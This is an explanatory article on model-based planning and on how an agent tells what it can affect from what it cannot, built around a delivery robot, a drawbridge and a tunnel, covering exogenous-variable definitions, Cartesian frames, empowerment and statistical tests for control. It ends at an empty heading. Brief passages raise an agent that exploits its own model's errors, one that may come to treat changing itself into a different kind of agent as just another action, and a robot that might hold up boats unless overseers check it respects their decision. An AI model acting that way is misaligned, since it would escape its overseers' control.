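# Model-based planning with goals and expectations: how an agent separates what it can affect from what it cannot

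## What a planner works with, and a worked example

In model-based planning, an agent predicts the results of its possible actions and takes those whose predicted results best match a goal. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program or a rat in a maze. *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists what an agent needs to reason about what to do: goals, a model of its environment and a model of its actions.

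An agent's actions affect only part of what happens next. A sailor can choose the heading but not the tide, and will miss the harbour if they ignore the tide. Two fields study how an agent can tell what it affects from what it doesn't, and how it should use that distinction. Reinforcement learning studies how agents learn to act from rewards. Agent foundations is more theoretical and studies what an agent is.

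### A robot, a river and a drawbridge

A small example with a delivery robot contains most of the difficulties. Such robots are common in teaching, and the same textbook, in *Prototypical Applications*, describes one that delivers packages, mail and coffee in an office. In this example, the robot is on one bank of a river with a parcel that must be on the other bank by step 3, where a step is one tick of the clock on which the robot acts. It can take either of two routes.

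The drawbridge is one step away, and crossing it takes another step. The robot can start to cross only when the bridge is down. Since the trip needs two steps and the robot has three, it can afford to wait at the bridge for one step. The bridge moves with the boat traffic, over which the robot has no influence, and from its starting place the robot can see whether the bridge is up or down. The chances from one step to the next are these:

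| Bridge now | Down at the next step | Up at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Up | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The tunnel takes three steps, which is all the time the robot has. The tunnel is clear with probability 0.75, but the robot cannot see inside before it enters and cannot turn back afterward. If it first uses a step to go to the bridge, it no longer has time for the tunnel.

There is also a large screen on the bank that shows frequently changing advertisements. It affects nothing else, but the robot's camera picks it up, and it may well change more pixels than anything else in view.

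### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment. For example, the robot is at the bridge, the bridge is up, the screen shows a shoe advertisement and one step has passed. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as waiting, crossing or entering the tunnel. A *transition probability*, written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. For any state and action, the chances of all possible next states add up to 1, so if a lowered bridge stays down with probability 0.8, it goes up with probability 0.2.

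A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. "Always take the tunnel" is a policy, and so is "go to the bridge and cross as soon as it is down". A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. The robot might get 1 for reaching the far bank by step 3 and 0 otherwise.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The textbook's section *Decision Processes* gives an example in which Sam is either healthy or sick and chooses each weekend to party or relax. When healthy, Sam gets a reward of 10 for partying and stays healthy with probability 0.7, or gets 7 for relaxing and stays healthy with probability 0.95. When sick, Sam gets 2 for partying and recovers with probability 0.1, or gets 0 for relaxing and recovers with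 probability 0.5.

A planner compares policies by adding up their rewards over time, usually counting later ones for less. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward next weekend counts for 0.8 times as much as the same reward now, and one the weekend after for 0.64 times as much. At this discount factor, Sam's best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, even though partying brings the larger immediate reward in both states. When Sam is healthy, partying is only slightly better, with a long-run value of 35.71 compared with 35.10 for relaxing.

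Unlike Sam's problem, the robot's has a deadline. A deadline can make the best action depend on the time as well as the place, as *Decision Processes* points out for any problem with a fixed number of stages. For example, waiting at a raised bridge makes sense after one step but is useless after two, so the robot's state needs to include the number of steps taken.

### World models and rollouts

The transition probabilities are facts about the river. A *world model* is the agent's own version of such facts: the part of the agent that predicts what will follow from the present situation and a given action. The agent may have to build it from experience, and in a world this small, counting is enough. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule:

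estimated P(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that s′ came next. If the robot's log has 50 steps that began with the bridge down, and the bridge stayed down in 40 of them, the estimated probability that it stays down for a step is 0.8. Counting is impractical when there are many variables, because the table of counts grows exponentially with their number. Larger problems need an approximation, now usually a neural network.

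The agent can feed a prediction back into the model to predict the step after. A sequence of future states imagined this way is called a *rollout*. Suppose the bridge is down and the robot imagines going to it and then waiting there. In one rollout, the bridge is still down when the robot arrives and has gone up a step later. The model gives that sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Rollouts let the robot find out that waiting beside a lowered bridge is a bad plan without losing a parcel by trying it.

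Researchers disagree on how much a predictor must do to count as a world model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the robotics literature applies the term to video predictors, models of compressed internal states, and even any predictive structure inside a large policy. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the predictions must depend on actions, the model must be able to run for many steps, and something must use its output to make decisions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adopts a definition in which a candidate sequence of actions is an optional input.

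A predictor with no action input can forecast the drawbridge and the screen as well as any other predictor. However, it is no use for choosing where the robot should go, because it cannot predict how the robot's position would depend on its action.

An agent is a small part of the world it models and typically cannot hold a perfect copy of it, so a useful definition of a world model has to allow for error, as the agent-foundations page *World model* argues. Zidan and colleagues describe *model bias*, in which the imagined future can drift away from the real one over a long rollout, and an agent that searches for the best predicted result may end up exploiting the model's mistakes. For example, if the robot's model wrongly gave the tunnel a 0.95 probability of being clear, going through the tunnel would look like an excellent plan.

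### Planning and habit

An agent can also act without a world model. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives rewards, and stores what it has learned as a policy or as values for actions in each state. After enough deliveries, the robot would have a value for entering the tunnel when the bridge is up, and it would act on that value without predicting anything about the tunnel.

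Moerland and colleagues note that an agent with a model can return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action each time, while an agent without one has to continue from wherever its last action left it, as people do in ordinary life. They also distinguish planning from learning by what the agent stores. A pure planner works out an answer for the current situation and can then discard it, whereas reinforcement learning stores a policy or a set of values for all states. Model-based reinforcement learning uses a model and also stores a general solution.

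The difference matters in practice when something changes. Suppose the port reschedules its boats, and a lowered bridge now stays down only half the time. Once a model-based robot has noticed, it changes one number in its model and plans again. A model-free robot has to keep making deliveries, and missing some, until its stored values reflect the new schedule.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed action and habit, which they test by making the reward unappealing. In an experiment Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats would no longer eat the pellets. When the lever returned, now disconnected, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although they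 had never been sick after pressing it. This suggests they combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness. A year later, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Making the pellets unappealing strongly reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect on the second.

The brain-imaging study *Motivational control of habits* describes how neuroscientists have mapped this contrast onto the two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which habit retrieves stored action values from memory and goal-directed control uses an internal model that links actions to future states. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a goal-directed action can look like a habit in the behavioural test if the experimenter has not really reduced the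 outcome's value, since someone who still wants the reward has good reason to keep working for it.

Knowing how an agent was trained also isn't enough to tell whether it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a model-free agent, meaning one trained without a world model, that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers found concepts in its network that a plan would need, traced how plans formed from them, and showed that intervening on those plans changed the agent's behaviour to match. The agent had learned to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and it performed better when it had extra time to compute.

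So the border between habit and goal-directedness is probably not sharp. In the discussion under the essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one participant argues for a smooth spectrum between the two. An awkward case from the same discussion is an agent that escapes mazes by following the right-hand wall. It seems to be aiming at the exit, but it is hard to find a model inside it.

### Expectations and goals

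A planner works with two kinds of description of the future. An *expectation* is the probability it gives to a future event or state, such as 0.8 for the bridge being down at the next step. (Statisticians also use the word for a mathematical average, usually called the "expected value".) A *goal* describes the outcomes the agent tries to bring about. The same sentence, such as "the parcel is on the far bank at step 3", could express either one. When the world doesn't match the description, the agent should revise it if it is an expectation, but try to change the world if it is a goal.

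The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had a story about this, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) discusses. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, he has bought the wrong thing, and crossing out "butter" will not fix that. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective's list needs correcting. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. On this basis, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with believing, and desiring with wishing and hoping.

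The robot's two kinds of failure likewise call for different repairs. If a lowered bridge stays down only half the time over a long run of steps, the 0.8 is wrong and the robot should change its model. One raised bridge proves little, since the model gives that a probability of 0.2. If the robot's plan isn't getting parcels across in time, the robot should change what it does. It shouldn't raise the 0.8 just because the delivery depends on the bridge staying down.

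The Alignment Forum essay *direction of fit* describes a robot built to shake hands, which starts with a stored pattern for how a handshake goes. A single parameter sets how far the robot revises that pattern to match the hand it meets. When the parameter is high, the pattern works as an expectation, and the robot gives way, making the handshake limp. When the parameter is low, the same pattern works as a goal, and the robot forces the handshake to conform to it.

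Human minds probably do not divide so cleanly. Sobel and Copp reject accounts that explain belief and desire by direction of fit, and some cases are mixed, such as the belief that a presentation will go well, which can help make it go well. An artificial planner is easier to divide, because its designer can decide which component learns from failed predictions and which stays fixed while the actions change. *On Goal-Models* proposes treating a goal as a model of the world as one wants it to be, which gives the two components the same form, but the designer must still decide which one learns.

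### What the robot can change

The variables in the example sort easily, at least informally.

| Variable | Do the robot's actions change its future? | Does it matter for the delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the robot and its parcel | Yes | Yes |
| Drawbridge | No | Yes |
| Screen | No | No |

The robot's position is the *controllable part* of this world, c, and many papers call such variables endogenous. The drawbridge and the screen belong to the *uncontrollable part*, u, also called the exogenous variables. The screen is also a *distractor*, something the agent observes but can't control and that is irrelevant to its goal. The robot can't control the state of the tunnel either, but because it can neither look inside nor turn back, its model needs only one number for the tunnel, 0.75.

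A raised bridge stops the robot, which has no control over when the bridge moves because that depends on boat traffic. The robot can choose when to arrive, though, and this partly determines whether it finds the bridge down.

A person can sort these variables easily because the description above reveals which ones the robot controls. A robot that starts with a camera and a log of its own actions has no such description. Its designers need an exact definition of control and a way to test for it in recorded data, even when the data are only pixels. They have to decide whether the robot should keep predicting the position of a drawbridge it cannot move, and how to represent a future with more than one possible outcome. They also have to state the goal and have the robot choose a route without assuming that the bridge will be down because the delivery requires it. A longer errand would need *subgoals*,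 goals that one level of the planner passes to the level below, such as "reach the bridge". If someone gives the robot a radio link to the bridge keeper, the drawbridge becomes controllable, and the designers must decide whether the robot may hold up boats to deliver a parcel, and how to check that it respects their decision.

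## Defining what an agent can and cannot affect

The drawbridge is hard to classify because it can stop the robot but the robot can't move it. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate what an agent affects from what it doesn't, and these classify the drawbridge differently, largely because they are meant for different purposes.

### Three ways to split the transition probabilities

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of variables u exogenous if the transition probabilities factor like this, where c is everything else and a is the action:

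P(c′, u′ | c, u, a) = P(u′ | u) × P(c′ | c, u, a)

The factor P(u′ | u) contains neither the agent's action a nor its position c, so neither affects the next value of u. The other factor contains u, so the uncontrollable part may affect the controllable part.

The drawbridge fits this definition. Let c be the robot's position and u the state of the bridge and the screen. If the robot starts to cross a lowered bridge, it reaches the far bank, and the bridge is up at the next step with probability 0.2. If the bridge is up, the same action leaves the robot where it was. The action's result depends on the bridge, but the bridge's probabilities are the same whatever the robot does.

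The equation also requires the next values, c′ and u′, to be independent of each other given the present situation and action. They are independent here because the bridge has to be down only when the robot starts to cross. If the robot were thrown back whenever the bridge rose during the crossing, c′ would depend on u′, and the equation would fail even though the robot still could not affect the bridge.

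The equation always holds trivially when everything is in c and u is empty, so Dietterich and colleagues look for the largest u they can find.

Separating what an agent can affect from what it cannot helps remove noise from the reward. In a mobile phone network, for example, the controller might lose points for every user with low bandwidth. Much of the score depends on how many customers there are and what they are doing, so a news event can make a good setting score badly. Let u be the part of the state the agent cannot affect, c the part it can, and a its action. If the reward is the sum of one part that depends only on u and another that depends on c, u and a, then any policy that is best for the second part alone is provably best for the whole problem. The agent can therefore subtract the first part and learn from the rest, but it still has to observe u, because u affects c.

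Suppose the robot's reward also includes a share of the screen's advertising income, which is 0 or 2 on each trip with equal probability. The robot estimates the value of the tunnel route by making repeated trips. The delivery reward has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the advertising income has a variance of 1. Dietterich and colleagues use a bound on the number of trips needed that is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the advertising income is unrelated to the delivery reward, including it makes this bound about 6.3 times as large and adds no information about the tunnel.

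Subtracting doesn't always help. Suppose the income were 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, and were always 0.5 when the tunnel was blocked. The two parts would partly cancel, and the total would have a variance of 0.125, less than the 0.1875 of the delivery reward alone. The bound falls exactly when the variance of the exogenous return is greater than −2 times its covariance with the rest.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use a stricter definition called the exogenous block MDP:

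P(c′, u′ | c, u, a) = P(u′ | u) × P(c′ | c, a)

("Block" refers to the assumption that no two underlying states can produce the same observation.) Here the factor for c′ no longer includes u, so neither part affects the other. But when the robot tries to cross, its next position depends on whether the bridge is down, as well as on its present position and action. The drawbridge therefore has to be in c with the robot's position, which leaves only the screen in u.

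Lamb and colleagues define the "control-endogenous" state to include whatever the agent can control and whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. A variable can therefore be endogenous in their sense even if the agent cannot control it.

They aim to let the agent discard u completely. They give the example of a divided freeway, where a model trained to reproduce everything in view would learn a different state for every arrangement of cars on the far side of the divider. Those cars can never interact with the agent, so it can forget them and still get around. But if the robot discarded u under Dietterich and colleagues' definition, it would forget the drawbridge.

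The version that Lamb and colleagues analyse also assumes that c is deterministic, meaning that the same c and the same action always lead to the same next c. The drawbridge can't be in u because it affects the robot, and it can't be in c because it moves at random, so guarantees that depend on this assumption don't apply to the river example.

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, relax the division in the other direction. Their system, Iso-Dream++, has one branch that predicts using the agent's actions and another that predicts without them. Usually the next u depends only on the present u, but occasionally it depends on c too. In a tabletop game like ice hockey, for example, the puck moves predictably until the agent hits it. In traffic, other cars slow down when the agent's car moves into their lane. Pan and colleagues point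 out that a driver who assumed other cars never react might follow the car in front in heavy traffic when changing lanes would be better. The equivalent on the river would be a bridge keeper who lowers the bridge sooner if they see the robot waiting.

A puck that the agent can hit is controllable with a delay, because the action moves the agent, which then moves the puck. Treating the puck as uncontrollable is an approximation that lets the system forecast its motion many steps ahead without knowing what the agent will do. This approximation seems reasonable when contact is rare.

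Although Iso-Dream++ is looser than the exogenous block MDP in some respects, its controllable branch also predicts the next controllable state c from the current c and the action a alone. In a driving task, therefore, other cars can affect the agent's car only by changing what the agent decides to do. This assumption works for a car that brakes when it sees traffic ahead, but it fails for a robot at a raised bridge, which cannot cross even if it decides to.

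| Definition | What the next u depends on | What the next c depends on | Where the drawbridge belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous state MDP (Dietterich) | u | c, u and a | u |
| Exogenous block MDP | u | c and a | c |
| Iso-Dream++ | u, and occasionally c | c and a | c, if the model is to predict blocked crossings |

The exogenous state MDP is the most natural of these for planning a delivery, because the robot can forecast the bridge's state once and use that forecast to compare every route. The exogenous block MDP is more useful for deciding what to drop from a camera image. All three describe the division, but an agent still needs an algorithm to find it in data.

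### Cartesian frames

The equations above assume that someone has already described the world with variables and listed the actions. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) assumes less. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that determines which possible world results from each pair. It contains no probabilities, rewards, or built-in notion of time.

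A small frame can be written as a table. In the table below, the robot sees the bridge before it chooses a route, so its options include policies that depend on what it sees. Each world records only the route and the bridge's starting position.

| Robot's option | Bridge starts down | Bridge starts up |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the bridge | Bridge route, down | Bridge route, up |
| Always take the tunnel | Tunnel route, down | Tunnel route, up |
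| Bridge if down, tunnel if up | Bridge route, down | Tunnel route, up |
| Tunnel if down, bridge if up | Tunnel route, down | Bridge route, up |

A property of the world, such as "the robot takes the tunnel", corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it is true. Garrabrant defines four things that an agent might be able to do with such a set:

- S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S. The agent can make the property true whatever the environment does.
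- S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that gives the same result as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same result as a₁ whenever it isn't.

"The robot takes the tunnel" is controllable, because the robot can ensure it by always taking the tunnel or prevent it by always going to the bridge. "The bridge starts down" is observable, because the robot can combine any two of its options into a policy that follows one when the bridge starts down and the other when it starts up. For example, combining the top two rows gives the third.

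"The robot goes to the bridge exactly when the bridge starts down" is also controllable, since the third row ensures it and the fourth prevents it. So the robot can control how its route matches the bridge's position without controlling the bridge. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first essay in Garrabrant's series on the subject, has a similar example about carrying an umbrella and treats neither kind of option as more basic than the other.

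If the camera breaks, the robot loses the bottom two rows. It can then no longer observe whether "The bridge starts down" is true, but it has no more control over this than before. Many things are neither observable nor controllable, including whether the tunnel is clear.

Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable. The main step shows that if S is observable, every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column had a world outside S in the row for a₀ and a world inside S in the row for a₁. Since S is observable, the agent must have an option a that copies a₀ when the result is in S and a₁ when it isn't. If a leads to a world in S in this column, that world must be the one a₀ leads to, which is outside S. If a leads to a world outside S, that world must be the one a₁ leads to, which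 is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists.

A set S is controllable only if one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it contains worlds inside S and worlds outside it, and S can't be observable. The proof requires at least one column, because in a table with no columns, any condition on all columns is true for lack of a counterexample. The proof requires no assumptions about probability or rationality.

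In the river example, the theorem rules out a policy like "if I take the tunnel, go to the bridge, and otherwise take the tunnel". The robot can't base its choice of route on that same choice.

"Observable" is used here in an unusual sense, meaning that the agent can make its choice depend on the property. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this definition has some odd consequences. An agent with only one option counts as observing everything, because it has no different options to combine. An agent that includes the entire environment can control everything but observe nothing.

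The definition of control is also strict. Suppose the worlds also record whether the parcel arrives by step 3, and the columns cover everything that might happen to the bridge and the tunnel. The robot can prevent delivery by staying where it is, but it can't ensure delivery, because in one column the bridge stays up and the tunnel is blocked. Delivery, the robot's only task, is therefore not controllable. In a more extreme example from Garrabrant, adding a column where a meteor strikes before the agent exists leaves the agent with no controllable sets. An operation he calls *assuming* deletes such columns, so that one can say the agent has control provided there is no meteor.

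### Where the agent stops

Everything so far depends on deciding what counts as the agent. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes this decision explicit by separating environment states, observations, the agent's internal states, and actions. Four maps connect them. For the robot, one map takes the river to a camera image, another takes the image to a stored belief such as "the bridge is up", a third takes that belief to a command such as "enter the tunnel", and the last takes the command to its effect on the world. A *Cartesian world model* is a decision process that includes these internal states but has no reward.

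This shows that an agent can lack control in more than one place. A robot with a dirty lens may still have working wheels, and one that sees the bridge clearly still can't move it. The essay also classifies agents by which of the four things they value. A robot that valued having a parcel on the far bank would differ from one that valued a camera image of a parcel there, even if the two usually behaved alike.

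The essay presents an objection to its own approach from work on *embedded agency*, the study of agents as parts of the world they act on. The boundary is part of our description of the world, not of physics. The robot's memory is hardware on a riverbank, so a flood could change the map from beliefs to commands, even though the model treats that map as belonging to the agent. The essay tentatively suggests that an artificial agent might cope with discovering this, since people kept acting after learning that they consist of atoms. But it also raises the concern that such an agent might come to see turning itself into a different kind of agent as just another action.

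In *Cartesian Frames*, a later paper written for philosophers, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) accept that the boundary between agent and environment is a choice and give rules for moving it. *Externalising* moves some of an agent's choices into its environment. For example, if the agent is a team, it can be reduced to one member, with the others treated as part of the environment. *Internalising* does the reverse. Internalising the drawbridge's position produces a larger agent, made up of the robot and whatever moves the bridge, that can control the bridge.

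I think that only partly answers the objection.

The rules relate one boundary to another, but they always start from an agent that can freely choose among its options, and they don't specify which parts of the physical world count as such an agent. In engineering, the boundary is usually clearer because the designer decides which signals count as actions. Where the boundary is drawn still affects what the agent can control. If the robot's action is "move forward", a slipping wheel is part of the environment, and if the operator and the bridge keeper work as one team, the bridge may be under the team's control.

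### Degrees of control

Suppose the robot also has a radio link to the bridge keeper, which adds a new action, calling. If the bridge is up, calling increases the chance that it will be down at the next step from 0.4 to 0.7. Calling has no effect if the bridge is already down.

In the equation of Dietterich and colleagues, the bridge moves from u to c because its next position now depends on the action. This would happen even if a call raised the chance only from 0.4 to 0.41. In a Cartesian frame, the bridge being down at the next step is still not controllable, because it sometimes stays up despite a call and sometimes comes down without one. It isn't observable at the moment of calling either, because in some circumstances the call decides the outcome. Neither approach measures how much influence the robot has.

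Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to their framework for future work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to several agents and introduces *manageability*, which means that an agent can ensure a property if other agents behave in particular ways with a stated certainty. The bridge keeper would be one of those other agents.

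*Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures control in bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. For a single step, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives this formula:

empowerment in state s = maximum over P(a) of I(a; o′ | s)

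Here o′ is the next observation, and I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that observation. The maximum is over how often the agent takes each action. The result is a channel capacity, as if the robot were using calls and silences as a code to send a message to someone who sees only the bridge.

Suppose the bridge is up and the robot calls half the time. The bridge is then down at the next step with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which leaves an observer with 0.993 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the robot called reduces this to 0.881 bits, and knowing that it didn't reduces it to 0.971 bits. The average is 0.926 bits, so knowing the action removes about 0.067 bits. The largest possible reduction occurs at a calling rate very slightly above one half and also rounds to 0.067 bits.

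Without the radio, the chance is 0.4 whatever the robot does, so its empowerment over the bridge is zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits of empowerment, while one that can choose perfectly among N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. A radio that always raised or lowered the bridge on request would therefore give the robot 1 bit of control over it. If the robot can reliably stay put, go to the bridge or enter the tunnel, it has log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of control over its next position.

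These figures are separate because each counts only part of what the robot observes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which components of the future state count. The choice of sensor matters because empowerment includes only influence the agent can perceive. If the robot's camera couldn't see the bridge or anything the bridge affected, the robot's empowerment over the bridge would be zero even with a working radio.

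Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. When the bridge is down, a call has no effect on the next step, so the robot's one-step empowerment over the bridge is zero. Over two steps, the bridge may go up in the first step, and a call in the second may bring it down again. That second call raises the chance that the bridge is down at the end from 0.72 to 0.78, so the two-step empowerment is about 0.0035 bits.

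That calculation follows the original definition, which fixes the sequence of actions in advance and looks only at the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which the agent can react along the way and the whole sequence of states counts. This version gives about 0.013 bits, because the whole sequence shows whether the bridge had gone up, and so whether the second call could have made a difference.

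Empowerment doesn't measure whether control is useful. A remote control for the advertising screen could give the robot a full bit of control without helping its delivery, while the radio provides only 0.067 bits but nearly doubles the chance that a raised bridge comes down. Empowerment also doesn't describe what the agent will do, because the calling rate in the formula is used only to measure the channel. A planner's goal determines whether it has a reason to use its control.

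Computing empowerment exactly also takes a lot of computing power in larger problems, so researchers usually approximate it. Salge and colleagues note that an agent calculates its own empowerment from its world model, which may be wrong. A robot that had never used its radio would have no record of what happens after a call, and could easily conclude that it has no influence over the bridge.

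## Testing recorded variables for control

Suppose the robot logs its own position, the bridge, the screen and the action it took in separate named columns. To test whether the robot affects the bridge, an engineer can predict the bridge's next position twice, once from the present state alone and once from the present state and the action. If including the action doesn't improve the prediction, the bridge may belong to the uncontrollable part. Camera images don't have named columns, so researchers use other tools, such as inverse models, which predict the action from the states before and after it.

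### Holding the present state fixed

Suppose a human driver steered the robot while it recorded the log. Nine times in ten, the driver took the bridge when it was down and the tunnel when it was up. In the long run the bridge is down two thirds of the time, so 900 trips would on average look like this:

| Bridge at the start | Driver's choice | Trips | Bridge down at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
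| Down | Bridge | 540 | 432 (80%) |
| Down | Tunnel | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Up | Bridge | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Up | Tunnel | 270 | 108 (40%) |

Among trips with the same starting position of the bridge, the driver's choice makes no difference to whether the bridge is down at the next step. If the starting position is ignored, choosing the bridge seems to help keep it down, because the bridge is down at the next step after 444 of the 570 bridge choices (78%) but only 156 of the 330 tunnel choices (47%). This gap appears because the starting position affects both the driver's choice and the bridge's next position. Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*.

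The false signal is as strong as a real one. If the starting position is ignored, the driver's choice carries 0.070 bits of information about the bridge's next position. A real radio call carries 0.067 bits when the bridge is up.

Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, give the example of a weather forecaster, whose statements carry a lot of information about rain but do not cause it. Earlier weather explains both the forecast and the rain.

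Holding the present state fixed removes the false signal only if the log contains whatever the driver was reacting to. Suppose the driver could see boats approaching, but the log doesn't record them. The driver's choice would then help predict what the bridge does, even among trips with the same starting position. Similarly, the forecaster would seem to control the rain if the log recorded only whether it was raining now. Choosing some actions at random avoids this problem because those choices don't depend on the boats.

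### Conditional mutual information

*Conditional mutual information* measures how much the action improves the prediction:

I(u′; a | s) = H(u′ | s) − H(u′ | s, a)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about the next value of u. The two terms are equal in the driver's log, so the information is zero.

A zero is not enough to make a variable exogenous in the sense of Dietterich and colleagues, because their definition also rules out influence by way of c. If the bridge keeper lowers the bridge sooner for a waiting robot, the robot's action adds nothing once its position is known, even though an earlier action put it there. The full condition is

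I(u′; c, a | u) = 0

This means that, given the present u, the robot's position and action do not help predict the next u. Equivalently, P(u′ | u, c, a) = P(u′ | u).

Some variables pass the test only as a group. For example, if the log has a column for waiting boats, the bridge passes when tested together with the boats but fails when tested alone, because the boats then count as part of c and help to predict the bridge.

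### Searching for the largest uncontrollable part

In a 2018 paper, Dietterich and colleagues built a search around this condition. Their search covers weighted sums of the recorded variables as well as the variables themselves, because one variable may mix what the agent can affect with what it can't. For example, the robot might record its own position along the bank and its distance from a boat ahead. Its actions change both numbers, but their sum is the boat's position, which the robot can't affect.

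The search solves this problem:

maximise the variance of u′, subject to I(u′; c, a | u) < ε

Here u consists of the state's components along a set of perpendicular directions, and c is what remains after subtracting u from the state. Maximising the variance favours a large u. The threshold ε is slightly above zero because chance patterns in a finite log make the estimated information positive even when the true value is zero.

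The information constraint makes this problem hard to solve, so Dietterich and colleagues replace the information with a *partial correlation coefficient*. For one variable and one action, this is essentially the squared correlation between the action and the next u, after linear regression removes what the present u explains.

The *global* algorithm first tests whether all d dimensions of the state are uncontrollable. It finds the d directions with the lowest coefficient and stops if that coefficient is below ε. Otherwise it repeats the test with d − 1 directions, then d − 2, down to one. If the test fails even with one direction, it treats the whole state as controllable. It can stop at the first success because the largest uncontrollable subspace contains all the smaller ones, but it may have to solve d large optimisation problems.

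The *stepwise* algorithm is faster because it looks for one direction at a time. It picks the direction for which the action adds least, ignoring c because it can't compute c until it has found all of u. It then tests the candidate against both the action and the rest of the state, and keeps it only if the coefficient is below ε. This test would catch the bridge keeper who watches for the robot. Each new candidate must be perpendicular to every direction already tried.

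The stepwise algorithm assumes that each uncontrollable variable depends only on itself and on those already found. Dietterich and colleagues have no mathematical account of the errors that result when this assumption is false. For example, if the algorithm tests the bridge before the boats, it may reject the bridge and never return to it.

A correlation test can also miss variables that the robot controls. Suppose the robot has a button that raises a lowered bridge and lowers a raised one, and the bridge otherwise stays put. If the robot presses the button at random half the time, knowing whether it pressed removes a full bit of uncertainty about the bridge. But the correlation is zero, because a press raises the bridge as often as it lowers it. Both algorithms would class the bridge as uncontrollable, although the robot controls it completely.

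The threshold can also hide a real effect. If the robot calls the bridge keeper at random half the time, the coefficient for the bridge is below 0.01, which is under the threshold of ε = 0.05 that Dietterich and colleagues used in their main experiments. The test would classify the bridge as uncontrollable even though the calls work. A lower threshold would detect the effect, but in a short log it would also classify variables as controllable when the robot has no influence over them.

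### Does finding the division speed up learning?

To test their algorithms, Dietterich and colleagues used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns a value for each action in each state. They used linear regression to predict the reward from the discovered u, then trained one learner on the part of the reward the regression did not predict. For comparison, they trained another on the full reward. Both learners observed the full state.

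The simulator for the mobile phone network used five days of hourly records from 105 cells. The learner set the signal level at which a user could switch to another frequency band. With either algorithm, learning converged in 165 steps. By then, the learner trained on the full reward had achieved 73% as much improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

Dietterich and colleagues also made an artificial system with 30 variables, half of them uncontrollable, and scrambled them together. Both algorithms again led to much faster learning than the full reward did. The global one beat an "oracle", a learner given the true division. They suggest that the algorithm may have found additional uncontrollable state. If so, the division they had built in was incomplete. Beating the oracle also shows that fast learning is only indirect evidence of a correct division. None of these learners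 was close to the best policy by the end of the run.

The researchers designed another system, with two variables, in which subtracting the uncontrollable reward should hurt learning. The uncontrollable part of the return had a variance of 0.235, less than the 0.388 needed for subtraction to help. As the theory predicted, the oracle learned more slowly than the learner trained on the full reward. The learners using discovered divisions kept up with the full-reward learner, apparently because the algorithms had found uncontrollable state that the researchers didn't know about.

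The most direct test of how well the algorithm separates controllable from uncontrollable variables used a system with three variables. The algorithm recovered the two uncontrollable ones accurately except in a few extreme states. However, most of the artificial systems follow linear equations, which suit a method based on correlation. A variable with only two states, such as whether a bridge is up or down, is harder for this method.

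### Actions missing from the log

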